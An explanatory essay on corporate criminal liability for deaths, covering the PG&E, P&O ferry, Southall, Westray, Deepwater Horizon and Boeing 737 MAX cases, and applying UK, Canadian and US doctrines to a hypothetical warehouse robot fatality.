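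### The San Bruno prosecution

On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. Federal prosecutors later charged the company with breaking the Pipeline Safety Act and obstructing the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, but not with homicide. According to NBC Bay Area's *PG&E Trial*, Judge Thelton Henderson told jurors that the case was "not about the cause of the San Bruno explosion".

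Much of the evidence concerned records. PG&E's database listed the pipe that exploded as seamless, but it had a welded seam, which engineers consider more likely to leak or rupture. Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say* quotes an email in which an engineer, Drew Kelly, wrote of "a ton of errors" in the data for this line and two others. Prosecutors also showed that PG&E had let the pressure on older lines exceed the legal maximum, then used cheaper corrosion surveys instead of the legally required tests.

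The prosecutors had to prove that PG&E broke the rules knowingly and wilfully. They told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees together. PG&E asked Henderson to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had added up intent in this way. He refused in December 2015, writing that prosecutors had not asked the grand jury to combine "innocent pieces of information" and that jurors could consider whether employees had collectively known about a legal duty and disregarded it. His ruling gives limited support to the broad reading, because judges rarely dismiss an indictment over mistaken instructions to a grand jury.

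Accounts of what Henderson told the trial jury conflict. Steve Solow, a former federal environmental prosecutor, wrote soon after the verdict that jurors could find knowledge by adding up what employees knew, and that PG&E's legal duty could establish wilfulness (Solow, *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*). Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) likewise described PG&E as convicted of wilful violations without proof that any particular employee had a guilty mind. But Nyquist and colleagues cite Henderson's final instruction on wilfulness by number, and report that it required jurors to find that a particular employee had acted wilfully. Their account is more specific and probably correct. If so, PG&E's conviction rested on pooled knowledge combined with one person's wilfulness, and the best modern precedent for the broad reading does not support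 it.

In August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of five safety violations and obstruction, and acquitted it of six other violations. Henderson imposed the maximum fine of $500,000 per count, $3 million in total, along with five years' probation under an outside monitor. He also ordered the company to spend up to $3 million advertising its crimes and perform 10,000 hours of community service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*.

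Courthouse News' *PG&E Guilty on Charges Stemming From 2010 Blast* reports that a week before the verdict, prosecutors dropped a claim that could have raised PG&E's fine to $562 million, without explaining why. California's utilities regulator had already fined the company $1.6 billion, more than 500 times the criminal penalty.

San Bruno's mayor, Jim Ruane, was disappointed that no individual faced charges. He said the trial had produced evidence that certain employees decided to ignore excess pressure and not to test pipelines properly. If he was right, prosecutors could perhaps have convicted PG&E based only on what those employees knew.

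### The warehouse under each rule

Suppose a safety law forbids companies from running robots near people without adequate supervision. A knowing breach is a crime, and a wilful breach is a more serious one. Supervision in the warehouse is inadequate only because of the combined effect of the miss rate, the staff cut and the muted alarms. After a robot kills a worker, prosecutors consider both crimes and manslaughter, which in this state requires recklessness.

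The engineer, the manager and the monitor are not guilty of any of these crimes, because each knew only one of the three facts. The table shows the company's position. *Science Applications* was a civil case, so its row depends on a criminal court adopting the same reasoning.

| Rule | Knowing breach | Wilful breach | Reckless manslaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior alone | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
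| *Bank of New England*, narrow reading | Guilty | Guilty only if the company was also flagrantly indifferent | Not guilty |
| *Bank of New England*, broad reading | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, if courts extended the rule to homicide |
| *Science Applications* | Guilty only if the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Life Care* and later Massachusetts cases | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
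| PG&E trial, as Nyquist and colleagues describe it | Guilty | Not guilty | Did not arise |

A single email could change most of these results. If the engineer sends the miss rate to the manager, and the manager also hears about the muted alarms, the manager knows both facts. A manager who then keeps the robots running may be reckless, and the company may be guilty of manslaughter without any aggregation. In states that follow the Model Penal Code, the manager would also have to be senior enough for the company to be guilty.

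The result also depends on who employs the engineer. In the original warehouse case, the engineer worked for a separate developer. A company's collective knowledge normally covers only what its own employees and agents know, so the deployer would not know the miss rate unless the developer had passed it on. If it had not, even the broad reading would probably fail, because neither company would have all three facts.

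### Knowledge and recklessness

What the warehouse company's employees knew between them shows that someone could have discovered the risk by asking the right three people. Failing to ask them may well be negligent, perhaps grossly negligent, but it is not reckless, because nobody decided to run the robots despite the danger.

An individual may also know all the relevant facts and still be careless rather than reckless. For example, a manager might read about the miss rate in January, approve the staff cut in March and hear about the muted alarms in May, but never connect them. Treating the company as one person with a perfect memory therefore does not make it reckless, unless the law also assumes that the company drew the obvious conclusion. Nyquist and colleagues make the related objection that aggregating intent would let prosecutors convict companies on a weaker mental element than they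 need for individuals.

Supporters of aggregation reply that without it, companies would gain by keeping their staff ignorant. For example, two companies might run warehouses with the same robots and the same staff cut. One holds a weekly safety meeting, where the manager hears all three facts and does nothing, while the other holds no meetings. If someone died in the same way at each warehouse, prosecutors could have a case of recklessness against the first company and none against the second, although the first was trying to find out about hazards. In 2003, in another case about a government contractor, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit similarly warned that if one employee had to know everything, companies would set up separate offices that did nothing but sign certificates.

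Solow answers that prosecutors can already use the doctrine of wilful blindness. If someone deliberately divides up information so that the company can avoid liability, that person has a guilty mind, and the company is responsible for it. This works when there is a memo telling engineers not to share test results with the warehouse. It doesn't help when the departments never talked because meetings cost money, which is probably more common. It may also be hard to prove why a company separated two departments, since an organisation chart doesn't show the motive.

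How much companies gain from ignorance depends on the other laws they face. Neither product liability nor the UK offence of corporate manslaughter requires proof that any employee knew of the danger. The argument for adding up employees' knowledge is therefore strongest in places like Massachusetts, where prosecutors must prove recklessness to convict a company of manslaughter.

The trial judge's instruction on "flagrant organizational indifference" in *Bank of New England* suggests a compromise. Prosecutors would have to show something beyond the three separate facts, such as that nobody compared the detector's miss rate with the staffing plan before the cut, that the monitor had nowhere to report muted alarms, or that the company ignored earlier near misses. Because this evidence would concern the company's conduct, a firm that made a reasonable effort to share information would have a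 defence. But the judge was instructing jurors about a reporting offence, and *Life Care* would rule out the same approach to manslaughter in Massachusetts.

Federal prosecutors seem to be losing interest in these theories. In December 2025 two senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual. One of them, Matthew Galeotti, specifically discouraged cases that rely on knowledge scattered among employees. This policy does not bind the states, which bring most homicide cases.

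With automated systems, the crucial fact may be in a computer log that no employee has read. The warehouse robots might record every crouching worker they nearly hit. Solow points to a 1964 libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the US Supreme Court held that stories in a newspaper's files did not prove that it knew an advertisement was false. The people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to know this themselves. By analogy, a company could argue that it did not know what was in its robots' logs.

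Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that the autonomy of AI systems can shield the people behind them from liability. They propose that courts treat what a system could predict as a stand-in for foresight, and use it to trace fault to the humans who built or used the system. A log full of near misses would be good evidence that the company should have foreseen the death. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would probably still need to show that someone had read the log.

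## How three disasters changed the law of corporate killing

English courts twice refused to convict a company of manslaughter by adding up its employees' faults, first after a ferry capsized and then after a train crash. Parliament eventually created a new offence based on how the whole organisation was run. In Canada, a mine explosion led to a law that lets prosecutors combine the conduct of several people.

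### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck as the ship gathered speed, and it capsized within minutes. The UK government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official investigation had confirmed by September 1987.

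The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was supposed to close the doors but was asleep in his cabin. The bosun saw that they were open but left them, because he did not consider closing them his job. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure somebody closed them. He thought he saw Stanley coming to close them and went up to the bridge, where the company also expected him to be before departure. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from there. Under the company's standing orders, he could assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody told him otherwise.

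In 1983 a sister ship had left Dover with its doors open after its own assistant bosun fell asleep. Its captain later asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers treated the request as a joke, and one asked whether captains needed a light to tell them "whether the deck storekeeper is awake and sober". Later requests also failed. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights to its other ships.

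Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official investigation, blamed Stanley, Sabel and Lewry. But he also found that the directors had not understood their responsibility for running the ships safely, and that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

### Why the P&O trial collapsed

Prosecutors charged the ferry's owner, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company first argued that it could not commit the crime, because old legal textbooks defined homicide as a killing by a human being. Mr Justice Turner disagreed and held that a company could be guilty of manslaughter through someone who acted as its controlling mind.

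The trial nevertheless collapsed in October 1990, after 27 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, Turner told the jury there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including Lewry. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against Sabel and Stanley. So even Stanley, who had slept through his duty, went unpunished, unlike Rafaela Vasquez in Arizona.

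Under the law at the time, prosecutors had to prove that each defendant had ignored or overlooked an obvious and serious risk that the ship would sail with its doors open and capsize. Captains who had worked for P&O testified that the risk had never occurred to them, and witnesses from other shipping lines did not establish that a careful sailor would have thought of it. Turner said the risk "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them". Lewry's lawyer said the same procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

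The captains' requests for a light cast some doubt on this conclusion, because a captain who asks for one has clearly considered that the doors might be open. But he may not have realised that the ship could capsize within minutes. The sister ship had come to no harm, and a near miss like that can make a dangerous practice seem safe.

Under the identification doctrine, P&O could be guilty only if one of the individual defendants was guilty and senior enough to embody the company. Once the cases against the senior defendants failed, the case against P&O failed too. Turner refused to combine several people's lesser faults into one fault serious enough for manslaughter. This favoured badly organised companies, because it is harder to find a guilty director when the board never gives anyone clear responsibility for safety.

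Small companies had no such protection. In 1994 an English court convicted a company of manslaughter for the first time, after four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The company, OLL Ltd, was practically a one-man business, so convicting its managing director, Peter Kite, automatically made the company guilty too.

### The Southall rail crash

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London hit a freight train crossing its path at Southall, killing seven passengers and injuring 151 people. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) describes how the driver passed two yellow warning signals before reaching a red one. He remembered the green signal before them and the red one after, but neither yellow. The train had averaged 116 mph over the last 3.6 kilometres, and he braked too late.

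Two devices could have helped him. The Automatic Warning System, common on British trains since the 1950s, sounds a horn at a warning signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Somebody had deliberately switched it off. The operator, Great Western, was testing a newer system called Automatic Train Protection, but that was off too. The driver knew this, and he had no second qualified person in the cab. Similarly, Uber's test car in Tempe had Volvo's emergency braking disabled and no longer carried a second operator.

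Prosecutors charged both the driver and Great Western with manslaughter. In June 1999 Mr Justice Scott Baker ruled that the company could be guilty only if a person whom the law identified with it was guilty, which ended the manslaughter case against Great Western. *Charges are dropped over train deaths* (Lashmar and Finn, 1999) reported that prosecutors had also dropped the charges against the driver. Great Western pleaded guilty to exposing the public to danger under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management".

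The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. The court held that a jury can convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter without evidence of their state of mind, because the test is objective. But it held that a company cannot be guilty of that crime unless an identified individual is guilty of it too.

The Attorney General's lawyer, Richard Lissack, had argued that the first answer should change the second. If prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind, he said, they need not find a person whose mind could count as the company's. He argued that Great Western owed its passengers a duty to run a safe system, and that a jury could decide whether the company had grossly breached it. The Court of Appeal replied that the identification doctrine determines whose conduct counts as the company's, as well as whose state of mind. Lissack also suggested that a series of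 minor management failures could add up to gross negligence. The judges rejected this too, finding no authority for it and clear authority against it.

Their argument that such a change was a matter for Parliament was stronger. Almost four years earlier, the Law Commission had published a draft bill that would have made companies liable for management failures even if no individual culprit was identified. The bill would have been unnecessary if the common law already did this.

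### The Corporate Manslaughter Act

Parliament eventually passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach.

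The duty must exist in the civil law of negligence. Examples are an employer's duty to its workers, an occupier's duty to visitors, and the duties that come with supplying a service or using a vehicle or machine. The judge decides whether the organisation owed such a duty. Public bodies have exemptions for policy decisions and for some military, police and emergency work.

A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of the organisation. Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety legislation and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. They may also consider official safety guidance and any "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that probably encouraged or tolerated the failure. The P&O managers' jokes about the warning light would be evidence of such an attitude. The Crown Prosecution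 Service adds that earlier near misses, cost cutting and disregard for the company's own procedures can be relevant.

Prosecutors do not have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death, because a company cannot foresee anything. They can still use evidence that individuals saw the danger, or should have seen it, to show that the breach was gross.

Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a regional manager can qualify if the region is a large enough part of the business. Senior managers' own failings need not be gross, but they must have contributed substantially to a gross failure by the organisation as a whole. Prosecutors can add the failings of several people together, as Lissack had wanted. A company is not guilty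 if only junior staff were at fault, and a single lapse by senior management may not be enough to convict it.

The breach must also have contributed more than minimally to the death. This can be hard to prove even when a company was plainly careless. After an explosion killed four people at a wood mill in Bosley, Cheshire, in 2015, prosecutors had evidence that the company's negligence greatly increased the danger. The trial judge still ended the corporate manslaughter case, because the explosion might well have happened without that negligence, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision.

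A court can impose an unlimited fine, order the company to correct the failings, and make it publicise its conviction. Nobody can go to prison for this offence, since individuals cannot be guilty of it even as accomplices. Prosecutors can charge them separately with gross negligence manslaughter.

### Few convictions, mostly of small companies

The first company convicted under the Act was Cotswold Geotechnical, in 2011 (Roper, 2022). One of its geologists had died when the sides of a trial pit collapsed, and the court fined the small firm £385,000. The following year Lion Steel pleaded guilty over the death of an employee, Steven Berry. He had gone onto a factory roof to repair a leak and fallen about 13 metres through a skylight (Gilbart, 2012, *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited*). The court fined the company £480,000.

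By the early 2020s British courts had convicted roughly 30 organisations, nearly all of them small or medium-sized companies. Few of the fines exceeded £1 million, and one street-sweeping firm with hardly any assets paid £8,000. The sentencing guideline, in force since 2016, allows fines of £180,000 to £20 million, depending largely on the organisation's size.

Prosecutors have had less success against large organisations. In 2016 a judge stopped the trial of Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, which had been charged over a patient's death. In 2025 a jury acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter but convicted it of a health and safety offence.

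Roper considers it unfair to call the Act a failure, and attributes the small number of cases mainly to the complicated enforcement system, not to the senior management requirement. The size of the convicted companies gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In a firm with eight employees, the person who organises the dangerous work is usually a director, but in a large company that person may be several levels below the board.

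But prosecutors have an easier alternative against companies of any size. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, they need only show that the company exposed people to a risk, not that the risk caused a death. The company must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A large company that pleads guilty to this offence, as Great Western did, can face a heavy fine without a manslaughter conviction.

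### Senior managers and other crimes

The 2007 Act left the identification doctrine in place for crimes other than manslaughter. In December 2023 Parliament loosened it for economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering by making a company guilty if a senior manager committed one while acting within the scope of their authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June, extends this rule to every crime. Chambers and Partners' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that section 250 replaces the 2023 provisions and covers offences under the law of any part of the UK.

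The definition of a senior manager closely follows the wording of the 2007 Act. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that it could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers. The manager's authority can be actual or apparent. Unlike the American rule of respondeat superior, section 250 does not require the manager to have acted for the company's benefit, so a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud against itself. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by May 2026, so courts have yet to decide how far down a company the definition reaches.

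Section 250 would probably not have saved the P&O or Great Western prosecutions. It enlarges the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, but one of them still has to commit the whole crime, so several managers' small mistakes cannot be added together to make one.

Courts also have yet to reconcile section 250 with the abolition of gross negligence manslaughter for companies. They might decide that Parliament would not have revived an abolished offence without saying so. Their ruling would matter most after a single catastrophic decision by a senior manager, which could satisfy section 250 but might not show the kind of management failure that the 2007 Act requires.

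### The Westray mine explosion

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray coal mine in Plymouth, Nova Scotia, killing all 26 miners underground. The mine had been open for about eight months. Justice Peter Richard, who led the public inquiry, found that the mine's ventilation was poor, that managers had let explosive coal dust accumulate, and that people had tampered with methane detectors to keep production going. Ten days before the explosion, government inspectors had ordered the company to deal with the dust, but they had not enforced the order.

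The province first brought 52 charges under its workplace safety law, then abandoned them to protect a criminal case. Prosecutors charged the mine's owner, Curragh, and two managers, Gerald Phillips and Roger Parry, with manslaughter and criminal negligence causing death. In 1995 the trial judge halted the case because prosecutors had failed to give the defence important evidence. Higher courts ordered a new trial because the judge appeared biased after privately telephoning the prosecution service to ask for the lead prosecutor's removal. In 1998, by which time Curragh was bankrupt, prosecutors dropped the case, saying they were unlikely to win.

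No jury decided whether the two Westray managers were guilty or whether their guilt would have counted as Curragh's, so the case did not fail because of the identification doctrine, which was already somewhat broader in Canada than in England. But the inquiry had described failings at every level of the mine, and Richard recommended that the federal government examine how the law held companies and their executives to account. The miners' families and the United Steelworkers union campaigned for a new law. In 2003, Parliament passed what became known as the Westray bill, which took effect on 31 March 2004.

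### Section 22.1

The bill added section 22.1 to Canada's Criminal Code, for crimes of negligence. To convict an organisation under it, prosecutors must prove two things.

First, prosecutors must show that one of the organisation's representatives committed the offence, or that two or more representatives did things that would have made one person guilty if that person had done them all. Representatives include employees, directors, agents and contractors. At Westray, for example, prosecutors could have combined one person's failure to clear coal dust with another's tampering with a methane detector.

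Second, prosecutors must show that the senior officer responsible for that part of the organisation's activities, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. Senior officers include directors, top executives and people who manage an important part of the business. This requirement gives a well-run company a defence even if its employees' combined conduct was terrible.

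The underlying crime is usually criminal negligence, which the code defines as showing "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. Despite the word "reckless", Canadian courts apply an objective test and ask whether the conduct was a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would have done. That test largely avoids the Massachusetts court's objection in the *Life Care* nursing home case that several people's carelessness cannot add up to one conscious decision to take a risk. Section 22.2, Canada's separate rule for crimes of intent or knowledge, does not let prosecutors combine several people's conduct.

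Transpavé, a Quebec maker of concrete paving stones, was the first company convicted under the new law. In 2005 an automated stacking machine with disabled safety sensors crushed Steve L'Écuyer, a 23-year-old employee. Transpavé pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death, and in 2008 a judge fined it $100,000.

On Christmas Eve 2009, a suspended work platform collapsed at a Toronto apartment building. Six people were on it, with only two lifelines. Four workers fell to their deaths and a fifth was seriously injured. Their employer, Metron Construction, pleaded guilty on the basis of negligence by its site supervisor, who was among the dead. The trial judge fined Metron $200,000, which Ontario's Court of Appeal raised to $750,000. The project manager, Vadim Kazenelson, received a prison sentence of three and a half years. In 2017 the mining company Detour Gold pleaded guilty over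 a worker's death from cyanide poisoning and was fined $1.4 million.

These convictions provide little evidence of how courts would combine several people's conduct to find a company guilty. Metron's supervisor was negligent enough on his own, and when a company pleads guilty, the court has no dispute to resolve.

### The warehouse under both laws

Suppose again that the warehouse company designs its own robots. The engineer knows only the detector's miss rate, the manager knows only about the cut from three monitors to one, and the monitor knows only about the muted alarms.

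Under the UK Act, the company clearly owed the dead worker a duty of care, and jurors could consider all three failings together. The outcome would depend heavily on who approved the staff cut. If the manager runs one of the company's 40 warehouses and made the decision alone, the manager may be too junior to count as senior management. If head office set the staffing level, or never required anyone to compare it with the detector's test results, senior management probably played a substantial part in the failure.

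The company might argue, as in the Bosley case, that the worker could have died anyway, but the earlier figures make that seem unlikely. Out of 100 detector failures, about 50 end in a collision when one monitor works with muted alarms, and only one does when three monitors have working alarms. If the three would have stopped every robot that the one monitor stopped, better supervision would have prevented about 49 of the 50 collisions. Evidence about the particular death could strengthen that inference or weaken it, for example by showing that the worker stepped out too late for anyone to react.

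In Canada, prosecutors would ask the jury to imagine one person who released the detector, removed two monitors and did nothing about the alarms. That person would look criminally negligent if they also knew everything the three employees knew. But section 22.1 mentions combining employees' conduct, not their knowledge, so the company could argue that each act must be judged by what the person who did it knew. Prosecutors could reply that the test is objective, and that any reasonable person would check the detector's miss rate before removing two monitors.

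The company's internal records would decide much of the case under either law:

| Record | UK Act of 2007 | Section 22.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the staff cut | Shows whether senior management contributed to the breach | Identifies the responsible senior officer |
| The detector's test report and list of recipients | Helps to show how great the risk was and who should have acted | Shows whether the senior officer could have compared the miss rate with the staffing plan |
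| Messages about muted alarms | May show that the company tolerated unsafe practices | Adds to the combined conduct and may show poor oversight |
| The robots' logs of near misses | Can help prove a gross breach | Can help prove that a senior officer should have intervened |
| Safety audits and minutes of meetings | May show that the company took reasonable care | May show that senior officers took reasonable care |

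The logs could help prosecutors even if nobody had read them, because under these two laws failing to read them can itself be part of the negligence. Under the American collective knowledge doctrine, by contrast, an unread log may not count as something the company knew.

If a separate developer had built the robots, British prosecutors could charge both companies, but they would have to prove a gross breach by each. Canadian law might connect the two more easily, because it includes contractors among a company's representatives. If the warehouse company had hired the developer to operate and adjust the robots, the developer could count as a representative, and prosecutors could combine its engineer's conduct with the monitor's. A developer that sold the robots and had no further role probably could not count as a representative.

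## Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX: employees tried, companies settled

US federal law has no equivalent of the UK's corporate manslaughter offence, but respondeat superior lets prosecutors convict a company for a crime that almost any employee commits in the course of their work. Prosecutors relied on that rule after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. BP and Boeing each admitted crimes by specific employees and agreed to pay large sums. Prosecutors did not convict any of those employees of the same crimes.

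### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well, about 48 miles off Louisiana. Another rig would come later to extract the oil, so the crew had to make sure the cement at the bottom of the well would keep oil and gas out until then. BP had designed the well and hired the rig and most of its crew from Transocean. Two BP supervisors, called well-site leaders, directed the drilling in 12-hour shifts. That day they were Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, who normally worked on a different rig.

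The crew checked the cement with a negative pressure test. Heavy mud fills a well during drilling, and its weight holds back the oil and gas. For the test, the crew replaced some of the mud with lighter seawater, released any remaining pressure and closed the well. The pressure would then stay at zero if the cement was sound and rise if something was leaking in.

The pressure in the drill pipe rose again each time the crew released it, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. The well-site leaders then switched the test to the kill line, a separate pipe, and nothing flowed out of it for 30 minutes. But the drill pipe still showed 1,400, and two open pipes into the same well should have shown the same pressure. The men on the rig attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", in which mud above a rubber seal supposedly pressed on the fluid below. No expert in the later civil trial had heard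 of such an effect in this kind of test. Shortly before 8 p.m. the well-site leaders declared the test a success, and Vidrine told the crew to replace more of the mud with seawater. Within two hours, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 men.

The kill line was probably blocked, and decisions made on shore help explain why. BP had separated the mud from the seawater with a thick leftover fluid designed to plug cracks in rock. BP believed it could dump the fluid at sea once it had passed through the well, instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. A contractor had warned that the fluid might clog narrow passages. BP's engineers had also changed the procedure for closing the well at least four times in nine days without a formal risk assessment. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* adds that neither the regulator nor the industry had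 a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate, blamed "an overall failure of management" as well as a series of missteps.

About an hour after approving the test, Vidrine discussed it by phone with a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston. According to notes of BP's later interview with the engineer, he told Vidrine that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in the drill pipe and none in the kill line. Vidrine answered that he was satisfied, and the engineer did not press him. For more than half an hour after the call, closing the well would still have prevented the explosion. The call makes Vidrine look worse because he ignored a specific warning, but it also means that someone on shore had noticed the contradiction and let the work continue.

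### The case against Kaluza and Vidrine

In November 2012 prosecutors announced charges against each of the two men for 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, 11 of involuntary manslaughter, and one of polluting the Gulf. Each count of seaman's manslaughter carried up to ten years in prison, and each count of involuntary manslaughter up to eight, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*.

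Seaman's manslaughter was the easier charge to prove because it requires only ordinary negligence. Congress created it in 1838, when steamboats regularly collided or blew up. The statute covers "every captain, engineer, pilot, or other person employed on any steamboat or vessel" whose negligence causes a death. The Deepwater Horizon floated and had no anchors, so everyone agreed it was a vessel. Prosecutors argued that Kaluza and Vidrine were plainly persons employed on it.

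The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, disagreed in March 2015. Judge Higginbotham (2015), in *United States of America v. Robert Kaluza; Donald Vidrine*, reasoned that if "other person" meant everyone on board, Congress would not have needed to list captains, engineers and pilots. He applied the rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the specific ones before them. Captains, engineers and pilots are responsible for running the ship itself, whereas Kaluza and Vidrine were responsible for a well. Prosecutors suggested the law might instead cover anyone working in the service of the vessel, but Higginbotham thought that would include a nanny employed by the ship's operator.

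The ruling depended on the two men's job descriptions and did not consider how careless they had been. Captains remain easy to prosecute under the statute. In *USA v. Boylan* (Owens and Koh, 2026), another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Jerry Boylan, captain of the boat *Conception*, over a fire that killed 34 people.

Under the same statute, a captain can go to prison for ten years for carelessness, but carelessness alone is not enough to convict an executive. An executive officer of a company that owns or charters a vessel is guilty only if the officer controlled the vessel's operation and "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the misconduct.

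Prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges in December 2015, conceding that they could not meet the required standard of "wanton or reckless disregard for human life". A Justice Department spokesman told Bloomberg, in *Deepwater Horizon Well Site Leader Pleads Guilty* (2015), that witnesses had testified several times since the indictment and that "the factual landscape has changed". Rig workers had said in the civil trials that the readings seemed to trouble Vidrine but that he accepted other people's explanations, which sounds more like poor judgement than indifference to human life.

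Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution charge, a misdemeanour, and received ten months' probation. His plea deal also required 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution. He then testified against Kaluza, who went to trial on the same charge in February 2016.

Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016) reports that the prosecutor, Jennifer Saulino, accepted that others had been negligent too but said a disaster can have more than one legal cause. Kaluza's lawyer, David Gerger, replied that Kaluza was off duty when Vidrine made the final decisions, and that several safety devices were broken, any one of which could have saved the rig. The jury acquitted Kaluza in less than two hours.

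Prosecutors charged only two other BP employees, both over what happened after the explosion. One was an engineer who had deleted text messages. The other was David Rainey, a former vice president, whom they accused of understating the size of the spill. A jury acquitted him of lying to investigators. Nobody in the onshore chain of command for the well faced charges, and nobody went to jail.

### How BP pleaded guilty through them

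BP had settled its criminal case long before those trials. In January 2013 it pleaded guilty to 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, two environmental crimes and obstructing Congress. It agreed to pay $4 billion, then the largest criminal settlement in US history. Fines made up $1.256 billion of this, and most of the rest went towards restoring the Gulf coast. The court also put BP on five years' probation and appointed outsiders to oversee its safety and ethics.

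The Justice Department and BP's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013) shows how little of the money was punishment for the deaths:

| Crime | Ordinary maximum fine | Fine BP agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Negligently discharging oil | $2.175 million | $1.15 billion |
| Killing migratory birds | $15,000 | $100 million |
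| Obstructing Congress | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $8.19 million | $1.256 billion |

The two environmental fines could exceed the ordinary maximum because of the Alternative Fines Act, which allows a fine of up to twice the financial gain or loss a crime produces. Courts don't count grief or suffering as financial loss, and the agreement did not apply the Act to the manslaughter counts. BP's fine for the bird deaths was therefore 18 times its total fine for the workers' deaths.

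BP admitted that it had caused the deaths through the negligence of Kaluza and Vidrine, though no court ever convicted either man of causing a death. It similarly admitted obstructing Congress through Rainey. Under respondeat superior, an employee must have committed the crime for the company to be guilty, but a court need not have convicted that employee. The Bank of New England, for example, was found guilty although the jury acquitted its head tellers. When a company pleads guilty, its admission replaces a trial, as long as the judge finds some factual basis for it. The admission does not bind the employees, who can still dispute everything in it.

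BP pleaded guilty almost 11 months before a trial judge ruled that the seaman's manslaughter statute did not cover the two men, and more than two years before the Fifth Circuit agreed. If BP had waited, it could have argued that its employees had not committed the crime. Prosecutors might have answered that the statute separately covers anyone who charters a vessel, as BP had.

BP had good reasons not to wait. Its admission about the deaths covered only ordinary negligence by two men on the rig. The government was about to argue in a civil trial that BP had been grossly negligent, which could almost quadruple the pollution penalty for each barrel spilled. In 2014 the judge did find gross negligence. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. Transocean's crew had carried out the test and agreed with the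 result, but the company faced no manslaughter charge. It had pleaded guilty to a pollution offence and paid $400 million.

### MCAS

The human supervisors in the two Boeing crashes were the pilots, and Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots about the automation until after the first crash. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

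The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one and did not compare them. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. They could stop MCAS permanently only by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

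Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and react within about four seconds, because it resembled a known emergency in which the stabiliser moves by itself. Yet the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and a false sensor reading set off several other warnings at the same time, none of which identified it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. The research on takeover times in cars also suggests that such an assumption is risky.

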